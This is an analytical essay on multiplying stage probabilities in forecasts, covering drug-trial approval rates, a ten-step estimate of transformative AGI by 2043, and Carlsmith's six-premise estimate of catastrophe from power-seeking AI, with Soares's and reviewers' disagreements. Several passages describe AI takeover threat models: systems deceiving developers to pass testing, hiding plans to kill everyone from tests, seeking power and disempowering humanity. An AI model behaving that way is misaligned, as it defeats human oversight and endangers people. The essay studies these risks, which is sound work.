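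### Scoring a forecast of an unlikely event

Good examples are scarce partly because forecasts of unlikely events are hard to score. A common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 10%. If the event doesn't happen, they score 0.0004 and 0.01, so the first forecaster does slightly better. If it does happen, they score 0.96 and 0.81, so the first forecaster does worse, by a margin about 16 times as large.

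Over many such events the better forecaster will come out ahead, but slowly. The average advantage per event is (0.10 − 0.02)², or 0.0064, while luck typically moves the gap between the two scores by 0.022 each time. For the total advantage to reach twice the typical effect of luck, a common standard for statistical evidence, the number of independent events has to be about

n = 16p(1 − p) / (q − p)²

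where p is the true probability and q is the other forecaster's number. That comes to 49 events for telling 2% from 10%, and about 250 for telling 0.4% from 2%.

Few people have published 49 stepwise forecasts of comparable events. Forecasts on a single subject also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because one mistaken belief, about AI for example, could make them all inaccurate. An election or an invention happens only once, whereas engineers can count accidents over thousands of reactor-years and more than a hundred Shuttle flights.

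People also remember misses, such as the Trump forecast, better than successes, so a list of famous misses would make the method look bad even if it worked well.

A fair test of whether the steps helped also has to compare the stepwise forecast with what the same forecaster would have said without them. If the right answer was 10%, a stepwise forecast of 2% was poor, but it was still much better than a direct guess of 40%.

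### Multiplying success rates in drug trials

Kaufman did give one example of successful stepwise estimates, the conversion funnel. An online shop can estimate its sales by measuring what share of visitors open a product page, what share of those put something in a basket and what share of those pay, then multiplying the rates. Kaufman wrote that such estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the overall rate directly, though he gave no figures. Researchers have published figures for drug development, which has a similar structure.

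A new drug normally goes through phase 1 trials for safety, phase 2 trials to see whether it works against a particular disease, and phase 3 trials to compare it with alternative treatments in more patients. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* describes an industry analysis of 7,455 development programmes at 1,103 companies between 2006 and 2015. In that analysis, 63.2% of programmes in phase 1 moved to phase 2, 30.7% of those in phase 2 moved to phase 3, and 49.6% of those in phase 3 ended in approval. Multiplying the three rates gives a 9.6% chance of approval for a drug entering phase 1.

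Forecasters can take the phase 3 success rate from trial records without imagining what a drug that passed phase 2 would be like, or working out why success in one phase predicts success in the next, because the rate comes only from drugs that got that far. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 drugs work. Phase 2 passes 80% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't, so 240 go on to phase 3, of which 160 work. Phase 3 passes 90% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't, so 148 of the 240 pass, or 62%. If companies had put all 1,000 drugs into phase 3 without running phase 2 first, only 22% would have passed. A forecaster who used the 22% would put the chance of passing both phases at 5%, when it is actually 15%.

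In more recent figures, a drug's chance of approval rises with each trial phase it reaches. *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* uses a 10.8% chance for treatments in phase 1, 16.0% for those in phase 2 and 44.1% for those in phase 3, which is about four times the phase 1 figure.

Multiplying stage success rates can give a misleading total even when the rates come from historical records. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, examined 406,038 trial entries for more than 21,000 compounds between 2000 and 2015. When they multiplied the success rates observed in each phase, they got a 6.9% chance of approval. When they traced each programme from its first trial onwards, they got 13.8%, twice as high. Their *Corrigendum* (2018) changed some of the phase 2 and phase 3 figures in the tables but not these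 two overall rates.

Wong and colleagues say the two methods can disagree because records are missing. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase 1, 60 reach phase 2, 30 reach phase 3 and 15 win approval, but the database lacks the phase 2 trials of 10 drugs that reached phase 3. Those 10 seem to stop after phase 1, so the phase 1 success rate appears to be 50% instead of 60%. Only 20 of the 50 drugs with recorded phase 2 trials go on to phase 3, so the phase 2 success rate appears to be 40% instead of 50%. Half of the drugs in phase 3 still win approval, so multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of 10%, when the true rate is 15%.

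Tracing avoids this error by counting any drug with a recorded phase 3 trial as having passed phase 2. A few drugs skip phase 2, as the Alzheimer's treatment aducanumab did. These are omitted routes in the sense used earlier, and tracing counts them as phase 2 successes.

But tracing leaves out programmes that are still running, which can bias its estimate downwards because phase 1 failures happen early while approvals take years. Suppose the records in the same example are complete, but 20 of the 60 drugs in phase 2 are still on trial. Half of the other 40 reach phase 3, and half of those win approval. Tracing then gives 10 approvals out of 80 finished programmes, or 12.5%, while multiplying the phase rates still gives the correct 15%. The true approval rate may therefore be somewhat above 13.8%, and multiplication is the better method if the records are complete.

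A forecaster with good records still has to decide which drugs to compare with. Wong and colleagues found an approval rate of 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. Their estimate for cancer drugs rose from 1.7% in 2012 to 8.3% in 2015. *Estimating clinical trial success rates and related parameters in oncology*, which used data from 2005 to 2018, put the cancer rate at 3.3%. In a forecast for a single drug, the choice of comparison group can matter more than how the stage probabilities are multiplied.

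### Forecasters who break questions into parts

Outside fields like this, most forecasters have to supply at least some of the probabilities themselves. The best-known group to do so with measured results is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team known for its superforecasters, generalists selected for their high accuracy. A participant commenting on Yudkowsky's post recalled that the top forecasters used stepwise estimates "all the time". The participant did not remember anyone thinking the method inaccurate.

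This testimony is useful because it comes from someone who watched good forecasters at work, but it is one person's memory. The project scored the probabilities forecasters finally submitted. A forecaster might list the steps, multiply their probabilities, decide the answer looks too low and submit a different one, so the score would reflect the adjustment as well as the steps. Accurate forecasters may also do well with almost any method. Only a comparison of stepwise and direct answers to the same questions could show what the steps contribute. The experiment with business students came closest, but it did not test a chain of steps.

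Tournament questions also tend to resolve within months or a few years, and forecasters can often look up how similar events turned out. They have much less to look up when the question is about an unprecedented technology two decades away.

### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

The most detailed stepwise forecast of this kind comes from a contest that Open Philanthropy ran on the future of AI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They call this transformative AGI and stress that it is a much higher bar than an expensive AI that outperforms people, or a cheap one that is good at some tasks and bad at others.

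The table gives their ten steps, each with a probability conditional on the earlier ones. The last column shows the product so far.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Finding a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Getting running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% | 3.8% |
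| Inventing cheap, good robots and producing them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massively expanding the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Avoiding derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| Avoiding delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| Avoiding derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| Avoiding derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| Avoiding derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

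The cost step lowers the result more than any other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that early AGI might need roughly as much computation as a human brain, which they put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, with wide uncertainty. In 2023, that much computing would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. The cost would have to fall 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold in 20 years to reach $25 an hour, unless AGI turns out to need much less computation than a brain.

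Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders discussed the multiple-stage fallacy at length in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely". They wrote that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they named two possible errors, missing parallel paths and failing to condition fully. They pleaded "innocent of both sins". They meant their steps to be generic enough to cover any likely route to transformative AGI. They said their 46% estimate for chips and power was substantially higher than it would have been if they had not assumed success at the earlier steps. They also assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would face more risk from war, regulation and engineered pandemics, but less from natural pandemics.

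They also put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, but the chance that war would delay transformative AGI past 2043 at only 30%, so they didn't assume that every severe war would cause such a delay. They put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%, so they were claiming that it was unlikely by 2043, not that it was impossible.

### Objections to the 0.4%

Readers raised the multiple-stage objection almost immediately. Some only cited the fallacy by name, which gave Allyn-Feuer and Sanders nothing to correct. The criticisms other readers made of particular steps are harder to answer.

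Much of the estimated risk from war depended on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan cutting off the supply of advanced AI chips, most of which were made there in 2023. But the war step comes after a step in which the world massively expands chip production, which would probably make it less dependent on Taiwan. Sanders conceded that their number might be too close to what one would expect given where factories are now. Yudkowsky's complaint about conditioning applies here, even though the forecasters were trying to avoid that mistake. The effect on the result is small, however, since even a 100% chance of avoiding derailment by war would raise the final estimate only from 0.40% to 0.57%.

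A more damaging objection is that success in one area can make up for failure in another. Suppose running costs must fall 10,000-fold, and that better algorithms and better chips will each bring a 10-fold, 100-fold or 1,000-fold improvement, with equal and independent chances. Requiring at least a 100-fold gain from both gives 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%. But a 1,000-fold gain from one and a 10-fold gain from the other would also be enough, and including those cases raises the chance to 67%. Careful conditioning doesn't remove this error, because the list includes a requirement that isn't necessary for the outcome. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for part of this within the cost step, where they averaged over a wide range of computing needs. But the trade-off extends beyond that step, since brilliant software could also make up for clumsier robots or fewer new chip factories.

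The list is also one-sided, because its last five steps cover events that could delay AGI and no step covers events that could speed it up, such as an international race, an investment boom or scientific breakthroughs by an early and expensive AGI. One critic gave each of these three a 5% chance of bringing about AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss that deadline. If the three are independent, the total probability of AGI by 2043 rises to about 14%, more than 30 times the original estimate. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. These small probabilities have a large effect because they apply to the 99% of cases in which the first five steps don't all happen. Sanders accepted that including such events was reasonable and would produce much higher numbers. The critic accepted that if the world were going to miss 2043 by decades, speeding AGI up enough to meet the deadline would be much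 less likely than a delay.

Compression is harder to establish. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, which would have to be 79% for their product to reach 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that getting above 10% seemed to require probabilities that "feel unreasonably high". They would feel that way to people who compress their estimates, but also to people who had correctly judged ten steps to be difficult.

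Sanders had done well in forecasting contests, including SciCast, a tournament about science and technology, but advised a critic not to give that record too much weight. That seems right, because most of the technology questions concerned events months or years away, and a good score on those is weak evidence of skill at forecasting a chain of ten steps over 20 years.

The estimate is also weaker evidence about catastrophe than readers might infer from its headline. An AI could be dangerous while it was still too expensive to replace most workers, and it could act through people it hired or manipulated instead of robots. With the cost and robot steps removed and the other probabilities unchanged, the product is about 4%.

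### Software, cost and robots in late 2026

Three years of progress have made some of the early steps look more likely. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Agents still fail at more than half of these projects, and the index covers only work that people can do at a computer.

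Some expert work already costs far less than the threshold of $25 an hour. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and eight hours at $25 an hour would cost $200. The step has not yet been met, because it requires costs below the threshold for nearly all tasks, including those at which AI still fails. The result is still evidence against using the size of the brain to estimate cost, at least for this kind of work.

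Robots are further behind. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. These success rates measure skill, but the step in the forecast also requires robots to be cheap and plentiful.

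Someone who now gave 90% to each of the first three steps, and kept the other seven numbers, would get 7.6% instead of 0.4%. Treating those three steps as certain would give 10%, and treating the robot step as certain too would give 17%. The remaining steps would still lower the estimate, and the objections about trade-offs and missing accelerants apply to them too.

The forecast stays open until 2043 unless transformative AGI arrives sooner. Its arrival by then would favor an estimate of 10% over one of 0.4% by a factor of 25, while its absence would favor the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1. Interim tests could be more informative, and Sanders named some in 2023. Sanders would become much more optimistic about AGI if, by 2030, self-driving cars could quickly learn to drive in new areas with unfamiliar signs and rules, and less optimistic if self-driving taxis still struggled with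 crowded parking lots.

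## Carlsmith's six-premise report and Soares's objection

Carlsmith's report multiplies six probabilities to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, whereas the forecast of transformative AI multiplied ten to estimate the chance that a technology would arrive. Nobody can yet check Carlsmith's estimate against the outcome. But Soares assigned very different probabilities to the same six premises, so we can ask how much of their disagreement comes from the method and how much from their views about AI.

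### The premises and their product

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats the list as a leading formulation of the argument that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity. The short names in the table are Thorstad's.

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world that represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

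| Premise | What it claims about the years before 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
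| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based his 65% estimate for the possibility premise on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other research at Open Philanthropy, and he invited readers to substitute their own figure. He had some doubt about the incentives premise because planning and strategic awareness may be less useful than they seem, and collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most tasks instead.

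Carlsmith gives the alignment difficulty premise only 40%, even though he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. A system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and developers can restrict those situations and the system's abilities. The premise also requires that dangerous systems look worth deploying, and Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many of them unless they deceive their developers.

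If those three premises are true, people are probably building systems that are both dangerous and tempting, so he gives power-seeking a 65% probability. The main reasons for doubt are that smaller accidents would probably have come first as warnings, and that companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid mistakes costing trillions. He gives disempowerment only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the permanent defeat of humanity. Carlsmith says he hadn't thought very much about the last premise.

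### Carlsmith's own doubts about the number

Carlsmith anticipates most of the objections to his report. He cites Yudkowsky and warns of the same three mistakes: too little conditioning, compression and omitted routes. Because the product is a lower bound, he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for omitted routes. He also points out that a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

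When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. An earlier version put the bottom of the range at 0.1%, according to his replies in the forum discussion of the report (Carlsmith (2021), in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*).

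Carlsmith was more sceptical of the argument for two broader reasons. The whole picture struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions usually turn out to be wrong. Also, most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both in his probabilities, but doesn't say how.

How he did it matters because a doubt about the whole picture affects several premises at once. If the picture is wrong, several premises will probably fail together, and if the first few turn out to be true, most of the doubt should disappear. Suppose the doubt justifies cutting the final estimate by a fifth. Cutting each of the first five probabilities by a fifth instead would multiply the estimate by 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which removes about two-thirds of it.

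In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no new probabilities for the premises, but small increases in several of them would double the product. For example, it would double if each of the first five rose by about a seventh, with the two 65% figures becoming 74%, the 80% becoming 91% and the two 40% figures becoming 46%. Raising disempowerment alone from 40% to 78% would also double it. Carlsmith had already told Soares that he was thinking of revising that premise, because a world with a trillion dollars of AI damage might be more likely to end in complete disempowerment than he had estimated.

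### Shorter and positive versions

To guard against some of these biases, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in an appendix with only three premises: APS systems are feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and deployed dangerous systems disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). Their product is 4.6%. Carlsmith lowered the probability of alignment difficulty from 40% to 35% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives, and without them fewer dangerous systems would look worth deploying.

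The three-premise version gives 4.6%, slightly below the six-premise version's 5.1%. It should be slightly higher, because it also counts catastrophes that happen without strong incentives, but the difference is small enough to come from rounding, and Carlsmith reports both as about 5%. The close match isn't an independent check, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The appendix doesn't show what he would have estimated if he had started with three.

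He also turned both versions around to list reasons to expect no catastrophe. He gave a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible, a 20% chance that incentives will be weak if they are feasible, and so on, which gives about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Each probability is 100% minus the original, so the result has to agree with the original 5%. He wanted to counter a framing effect in which people think scepticism is a virtue and give a low probability to whatever claim they are shown.

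Soares correctly replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the reversal does nothing to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy. In the positive version, any one reason is enough for humanity to escape, so someone who answers 50% to all six questions gets a 98% chance of escape, which is equivalent to the original's 2% chance of catastrophe. He proposed also listing what survival requires and multiplying those probabilities.

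### Why Soares's probabilities are higher

Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned, and agreed that the risk was at least 5%. But he assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises of the shorter version, where Carlsmith had assigned 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares's probabilities multiply to 77%, and most of the remaining 23% comes from the chance that dangerous AI takes longer to arrive than he expected.

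On timing, Soares noted that sceptics used to name specific things AI could not do, such as recognising images or playing Go, but by 2021 could name only vaguer obstacles. Carlsmith thought this might show only that people didn't understand the problem well enough to say what was missing. He compared AI to brain emulation, where 50 years of impressive neuroscience may have achieved less than half of what is needed. The freelance projects and physics calculations that AI systems completed in 2026 support Soares's view on this premise. But raising the premise's probability to 100% would increase the product of Carlsmith's six probabilities only from 5.1% to 7.9%.

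They disagree far more about alignment. Soares thinks the technical problem need not be extraordinarily hard, only too hard to solve between when the first team builds a sufficiently capable system and when somebody deploys one. He also expects competition to push people into deploying systems that don't even look very safe. In one of his scenarios, developers discover that a system is planning to kill everyone, retrain it until the plans no longer show up in their tests, and carry on. He compared hoping that alignment will turn out to be easy to hoping that one's code has no bugs.

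Carlsmith found some of this plausible but thought that plans to kill everyone would cause much more alarm than that. He expected researchers to have years to learn about the real problem by studying sufficiently powerful systems, and he expected long delays before large-scale deployment, as with self-driving cars. He also thought AI systems might simply do what their developers train them to do.

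Soares and Carlsmith differ most, at 95% and 20%, on whether dangerous systems would cause a catastrophe once deployed. Soares thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, because AI might pass through that range of ability very quickly. If a warning did come, he expected governments to waste it, as he believed they were wasting the lessons of COVID-19. Carlsmith called the pandemic example fairly compelling, but pointed to the world's reaction to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change the course of AI development, but thought a system was unlikely to be capable of exactly that much harm and no more.

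Some of the difference may come from definitions. Soares said he was using his own idea of a dangerous AI system rather than Carlsmith's definition. He had in mind a system capable of the long, deep reasoning needed for feats such as designing lethal nanomachines. Such a system is more likely to defeat humanity if it escapes control, so his 95% and Carlsmith's 20% are not estimates of exactly the same event.

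### Does the list pull the answer down?

Soares also thought that the format had lowered Carlsmith's estimate, and he worried that the estimate came mostly from the fallacy. Someone who assigned 50% to every step would get 1.6% from six steps and 12.5% from three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%.

The match with the geometric mean is weak evidence. If the number of steps determined the answer, the three-step estimate should have been about eight times as high as the six-step estimate, but the two are nearly equal. Carlsmith's effort to be consistent could explain why they agree, but his probabilities also don't fit the pattern well. In the shorter version he gave 35% and 20%, well below the 50% that someone merely trying to sound uncertain would give.

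Compression towards 50% would not explain a large error in the six-step version either. Suppose Carlsmith had shifted each answer a third of the way from his real belief towards 50%. Undoing this raises 65% to 72.5% and 80% to 95%, but lowers both 40% figures to 35%. Even with the last premise raised to 100%, the product is only 6.1%.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are conjunctive, such as his prediction about lightning, a shark and the lottery. But he added that even this example has a hidden shared cause. If you won the lottery just before New Year's Day, you should suspect that whoever made the prediction had some strange foresight, and take the shark part more seriously. A more ordinary example is a chief executive's detailed plan for a company. The steps are more likely to succeed together than they look, because the person who chose them can also push for them.

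He thought three steps were close to the minimum for AI. AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it and die as a result. In his view, reasonable people can be unsure about each step for largely separate reasons, so he rejected the suggestion that he had lengthened the argument to lower the probability. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a similar view in the forum discussion of Carlsmith's draft. He called the argument "brittle and conjunctive", since people must be able to build such AI, choose to build it, and end up with systems that turn against them despite every incentive to prevent that. But he also advised anyone who saw a single explanation for several steps to reason about that explanation directly.

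Soares agreed that some arguments are naturally conjunctive, but he objected that Carlsmith's later probabilities weren't extreme enough for a world in which the early premises had already come true. Carlsmith suggested three shared causes that could become premises: very rapid AI progress, the general incompetence of governments and companies, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general.

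He doubted, though, that the ease of alignment has much to do with when AI arrives or how well the world responds. He thought they were connected mainly as evidence, since a forecaster who saw one of Yudkowsky's predictions come true would find the others more credible. That kind of connection is enough to affect a stepwise estimate, as it was in the example of the commuter's bus and train.

The two men's numbers give a sense of how much this could matter. Soares also worked through the six-premise version and got 69%. Imagine a forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance that Soares's six probabilities are the right ones and a 90% chance that Carlsmith's are. Averaging the two sets premise by premise and then multiplying gives 7.3%. The correct calculation keeps the two views separate:

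0.1 × 69% + 0.9 × 5.1% = 11.5%

The premise-by-premise method understates the risk by more than a third, because the forecaster never gives more weight to Soares's numbers as his predictions come true. Once all six premises have come true, the forecaster should think it 60% likely that Soares's numbers were right.

The same calculation raises a problem for the original 5%. Anyone who gives a 10% chance to Soares's view gets 6.9% from that view, before adding any risk from the other 90%. An overall estimate of 5.1% therefore implies at most a 7% chance that someone as worried as Soares is right. Carlsmith may have been that confident in 2021, but it seems more likely that he hadn't fully allowed for the connection between the premises. His later estimate of more than 10% is easier to reconcile with giving the pessimists a modest chance of being right.

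Carlsmith didn't think the omitted routes accounted for much of the risk. Almost any story of AI taking power includes capable systems, enormous damage and the defeat of humanity, so the premises most likely to be false in a catastrophe are those about incentives and alignment difficulty. People might build dangerous systems without strong incentives, deploy them by accident, or mishandle alignment even if it is easy. Soares also named accidental deployment, along with a general category of surprises that violate some clause of the argument. Carlsmith told readers of his draft that he didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% estimate would double to 10%.

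### How much of the gap comes from method

In May 2021 Carlsmith predicted that people who disagreed strongly with his result would mostly disagree about the premises themselves. He thought few would accept his probabilities for the premises and object only to multiplying them. Soares's six-step figures can be compared directly with Carlsmith's.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
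|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 95% | 1.5 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 13.4 |

Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates still differ by 64 percentage points when they use the same six premises and the same arithmetic. Moving from three steps to six lowered Soares's estimate by only 8 points, from 77% to 69%. He had guessed in advance that the longer list would give him a lower number, and he took the drop as a sign that he was prone to the fallacy himself. The drop may not show even that, because he chose the six figures off the cuff, to the nearest 5%, and rounding alone could put their product anywhere from 59% to 77%.

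However, Soares's result shows only how the longer list affected his own estimate. Adding steps lowers an estimate only slightly when nearly all the probabilities are above 90%, but could lower it much more for a person with more moderate views. Carlsmith's possible errors have to be estimated separately. Undoing compression raises his 5.1% to about 6%. Giving Soares's view a 10% chance, and handling the connection between the premises correctly, raises it to 11.5%. Doubling that for omitted routes, the most Carlsmith would allow, gives 23%.

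On these generous assumptions, the difference in method accounts for about 18 of the 72 percentage points between 5% and 77%, and disagreement about AI accounts for the rest. A forecaster who gave Soares's view a 50% chance would get 37% before counting any omitted routes, but that forecaster would already agree with much of what Soares believes about AI.

Most of that disagreement is over two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Replacing only Carlsmith's figures for these two with Soares's would raise the product from 5.1% to 27%. Both figures depend partly on how competently people would respond to danger, which Soares and Carlsmith judge very differently, so if one figure is wrong, the other probably is too.

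Thorstad disputes the same part of the argument from the opposite side, arguing that the usual defences of alignment difficulty and power-seeking show only that power would be useful to AI systems with many different goals. Money would be useful to most people too, but few would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad says defenders of the argument would have to show that AI systems are likely to pursue power even if doing so would permanently disempower humanity. A reader persuaded by this might put alignment difficulty at 10%, which would lower Carlsmith's product to 1.3%, while Soares's 90% would raise it to 12%.

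## What reviewers' and superforecasters' numbers show

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own probabilities on Carlsmith's six premises. Carlsmith published twelve reviewers' answers, with his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Nine reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises, and eight of those nine appear in the table below. They are the philosophers David Thorstad, Christian Tarsney and Ben Levinstein, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called himself less steeped in the AI debate. The ninth, an anonymous software engineer, gave premise probabilities that multiply to 2.3% and an overall probability of 2%.

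| Reviewer | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
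| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

### Why most of the totals match

For everyone in the table except Kokotajlo, the stated total equals the product of the six probabilities, apart from rounding. This is probably only because the reviewers multiplied. The questionnaire asked for the total near the end, just after a summary of how Carlsmith's six probabilities combine to about 5%. Garfinkel wrote in his copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* that "My answers imply a probability of .4%", and another total, 0.00002%, is too small to have come from intuition. If the reviewers had estimated the total separately, the matches would be good evidence that six steps lead people to the same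 answer as a direct estimate.

Garfinkel's product surprised him. He later commented that he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent, about five times as much. Both he and Carlsmith were open to the idea that having so many premises had biased Garfinkel's answer downwards, even if the argument really is conjunctive. But the spinner and marble experiments suggest that such a gap would appear even if all six of Garfinkel's numbers were right, so his surprise doesn't show which answer was better.

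He also found it hard to judge power-seeking and disempowerment separately. A trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash, a pandemic or a policy that slows economic growth, and some of these would be much more alarming than others as signs of what AI might do next. He would have preferred to skip the power-seeking premise and estimate disempowerment directly.

Aschenbrenner (2021), answering the same form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, kept Carlsmith's figures for three premises and changed the other three. Two of the changes may count the same doubt twice. Aschenbrenner thought misaligned systems would probably be only subtly misaligned, so he gave disempowerment 20%, mostly counting only disempowerment that would be catastrophic. But if the 20% covers only catastrophic cases, the last premise, that disempowerment would be catastrophic, should get 100%. Aschenbrenner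 gave it 50%, which halves the total from 1% to 0.5%. He did say these steps no longer fitted his views very well.

### Kokotajlo's adjustment

Kokotajlo put the risk at 65% although his answers multiply to 44%, and said that the multiple-stage fallacy was part of the reason. The adjustment is larger than it looks, because he gave only a 77% chance that anyone could build the relevant AI systems by 2070. For the product to reach 65%, the other five premises would need an average probability of about 97%, but his figures average 89%. Routes to catastrophe that the premises omit could also explain the difference, but catastrophe would have to follow by such routes in nearly two-thirds of the cases where the systems are possible and some other premise fails.

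Soares made a similar adjustment. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he said that even his 77% seemed a bit low, partly because he had not properly allowed for the fallacy. He and Kokotajlo were already the two most worried reviewers. Garfinkel had reason to make a proportionally larger correction but left his total at 0.4%. Lifland also kept the product as his total, although he worried in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the report's framing lowers everyone's estimates. The reviewers therefore handled the possible bias inconsistently, and averaging their published totals would not remove it.

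### How far apart the products are

The highest product in the table is about two million times the lowest, so a list of six premises doesn't force everyone to the same answer. Someone who answered 50% throughout would get 1.6%, and none of the eight products lies between 0.6% and 3%. The format could still be biased, because halving every product would leave the ratio between the highest and lowest unchanged.

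One reader of the reviews guffawed at Thorstad's total of 0.00002%. Another replied that very low probabilities aren't wrong in principle, which is true of a lottery ticket. But Thorstad's total leaves less than a 1 in 200,000 chance that Carlsmith's six probabilities are right, because any larger chance would by itself push the total higher. Few philosophical disagreements justify such confidence. The estimate may also involve too little conditioning. Thorstad gave alignment difficulty a 1 in 1,000 chance, so anyone with that view who learned that alignment was difficult should suspect that they had misunderstood AI. His next two answers, 30% and 0.5%, would then need to reflect much lower confidence in his understanding. He had a separate reason for the 0.5%, since he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent, but he would need to still hold that doubt after learning he had been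 wrong about alignment.

### The superforecaster project

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them labelled AI experts, answered the questions individually. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other and revise their answers. Other superforecasters also added forecasts there. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final round and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

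| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, working alone | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
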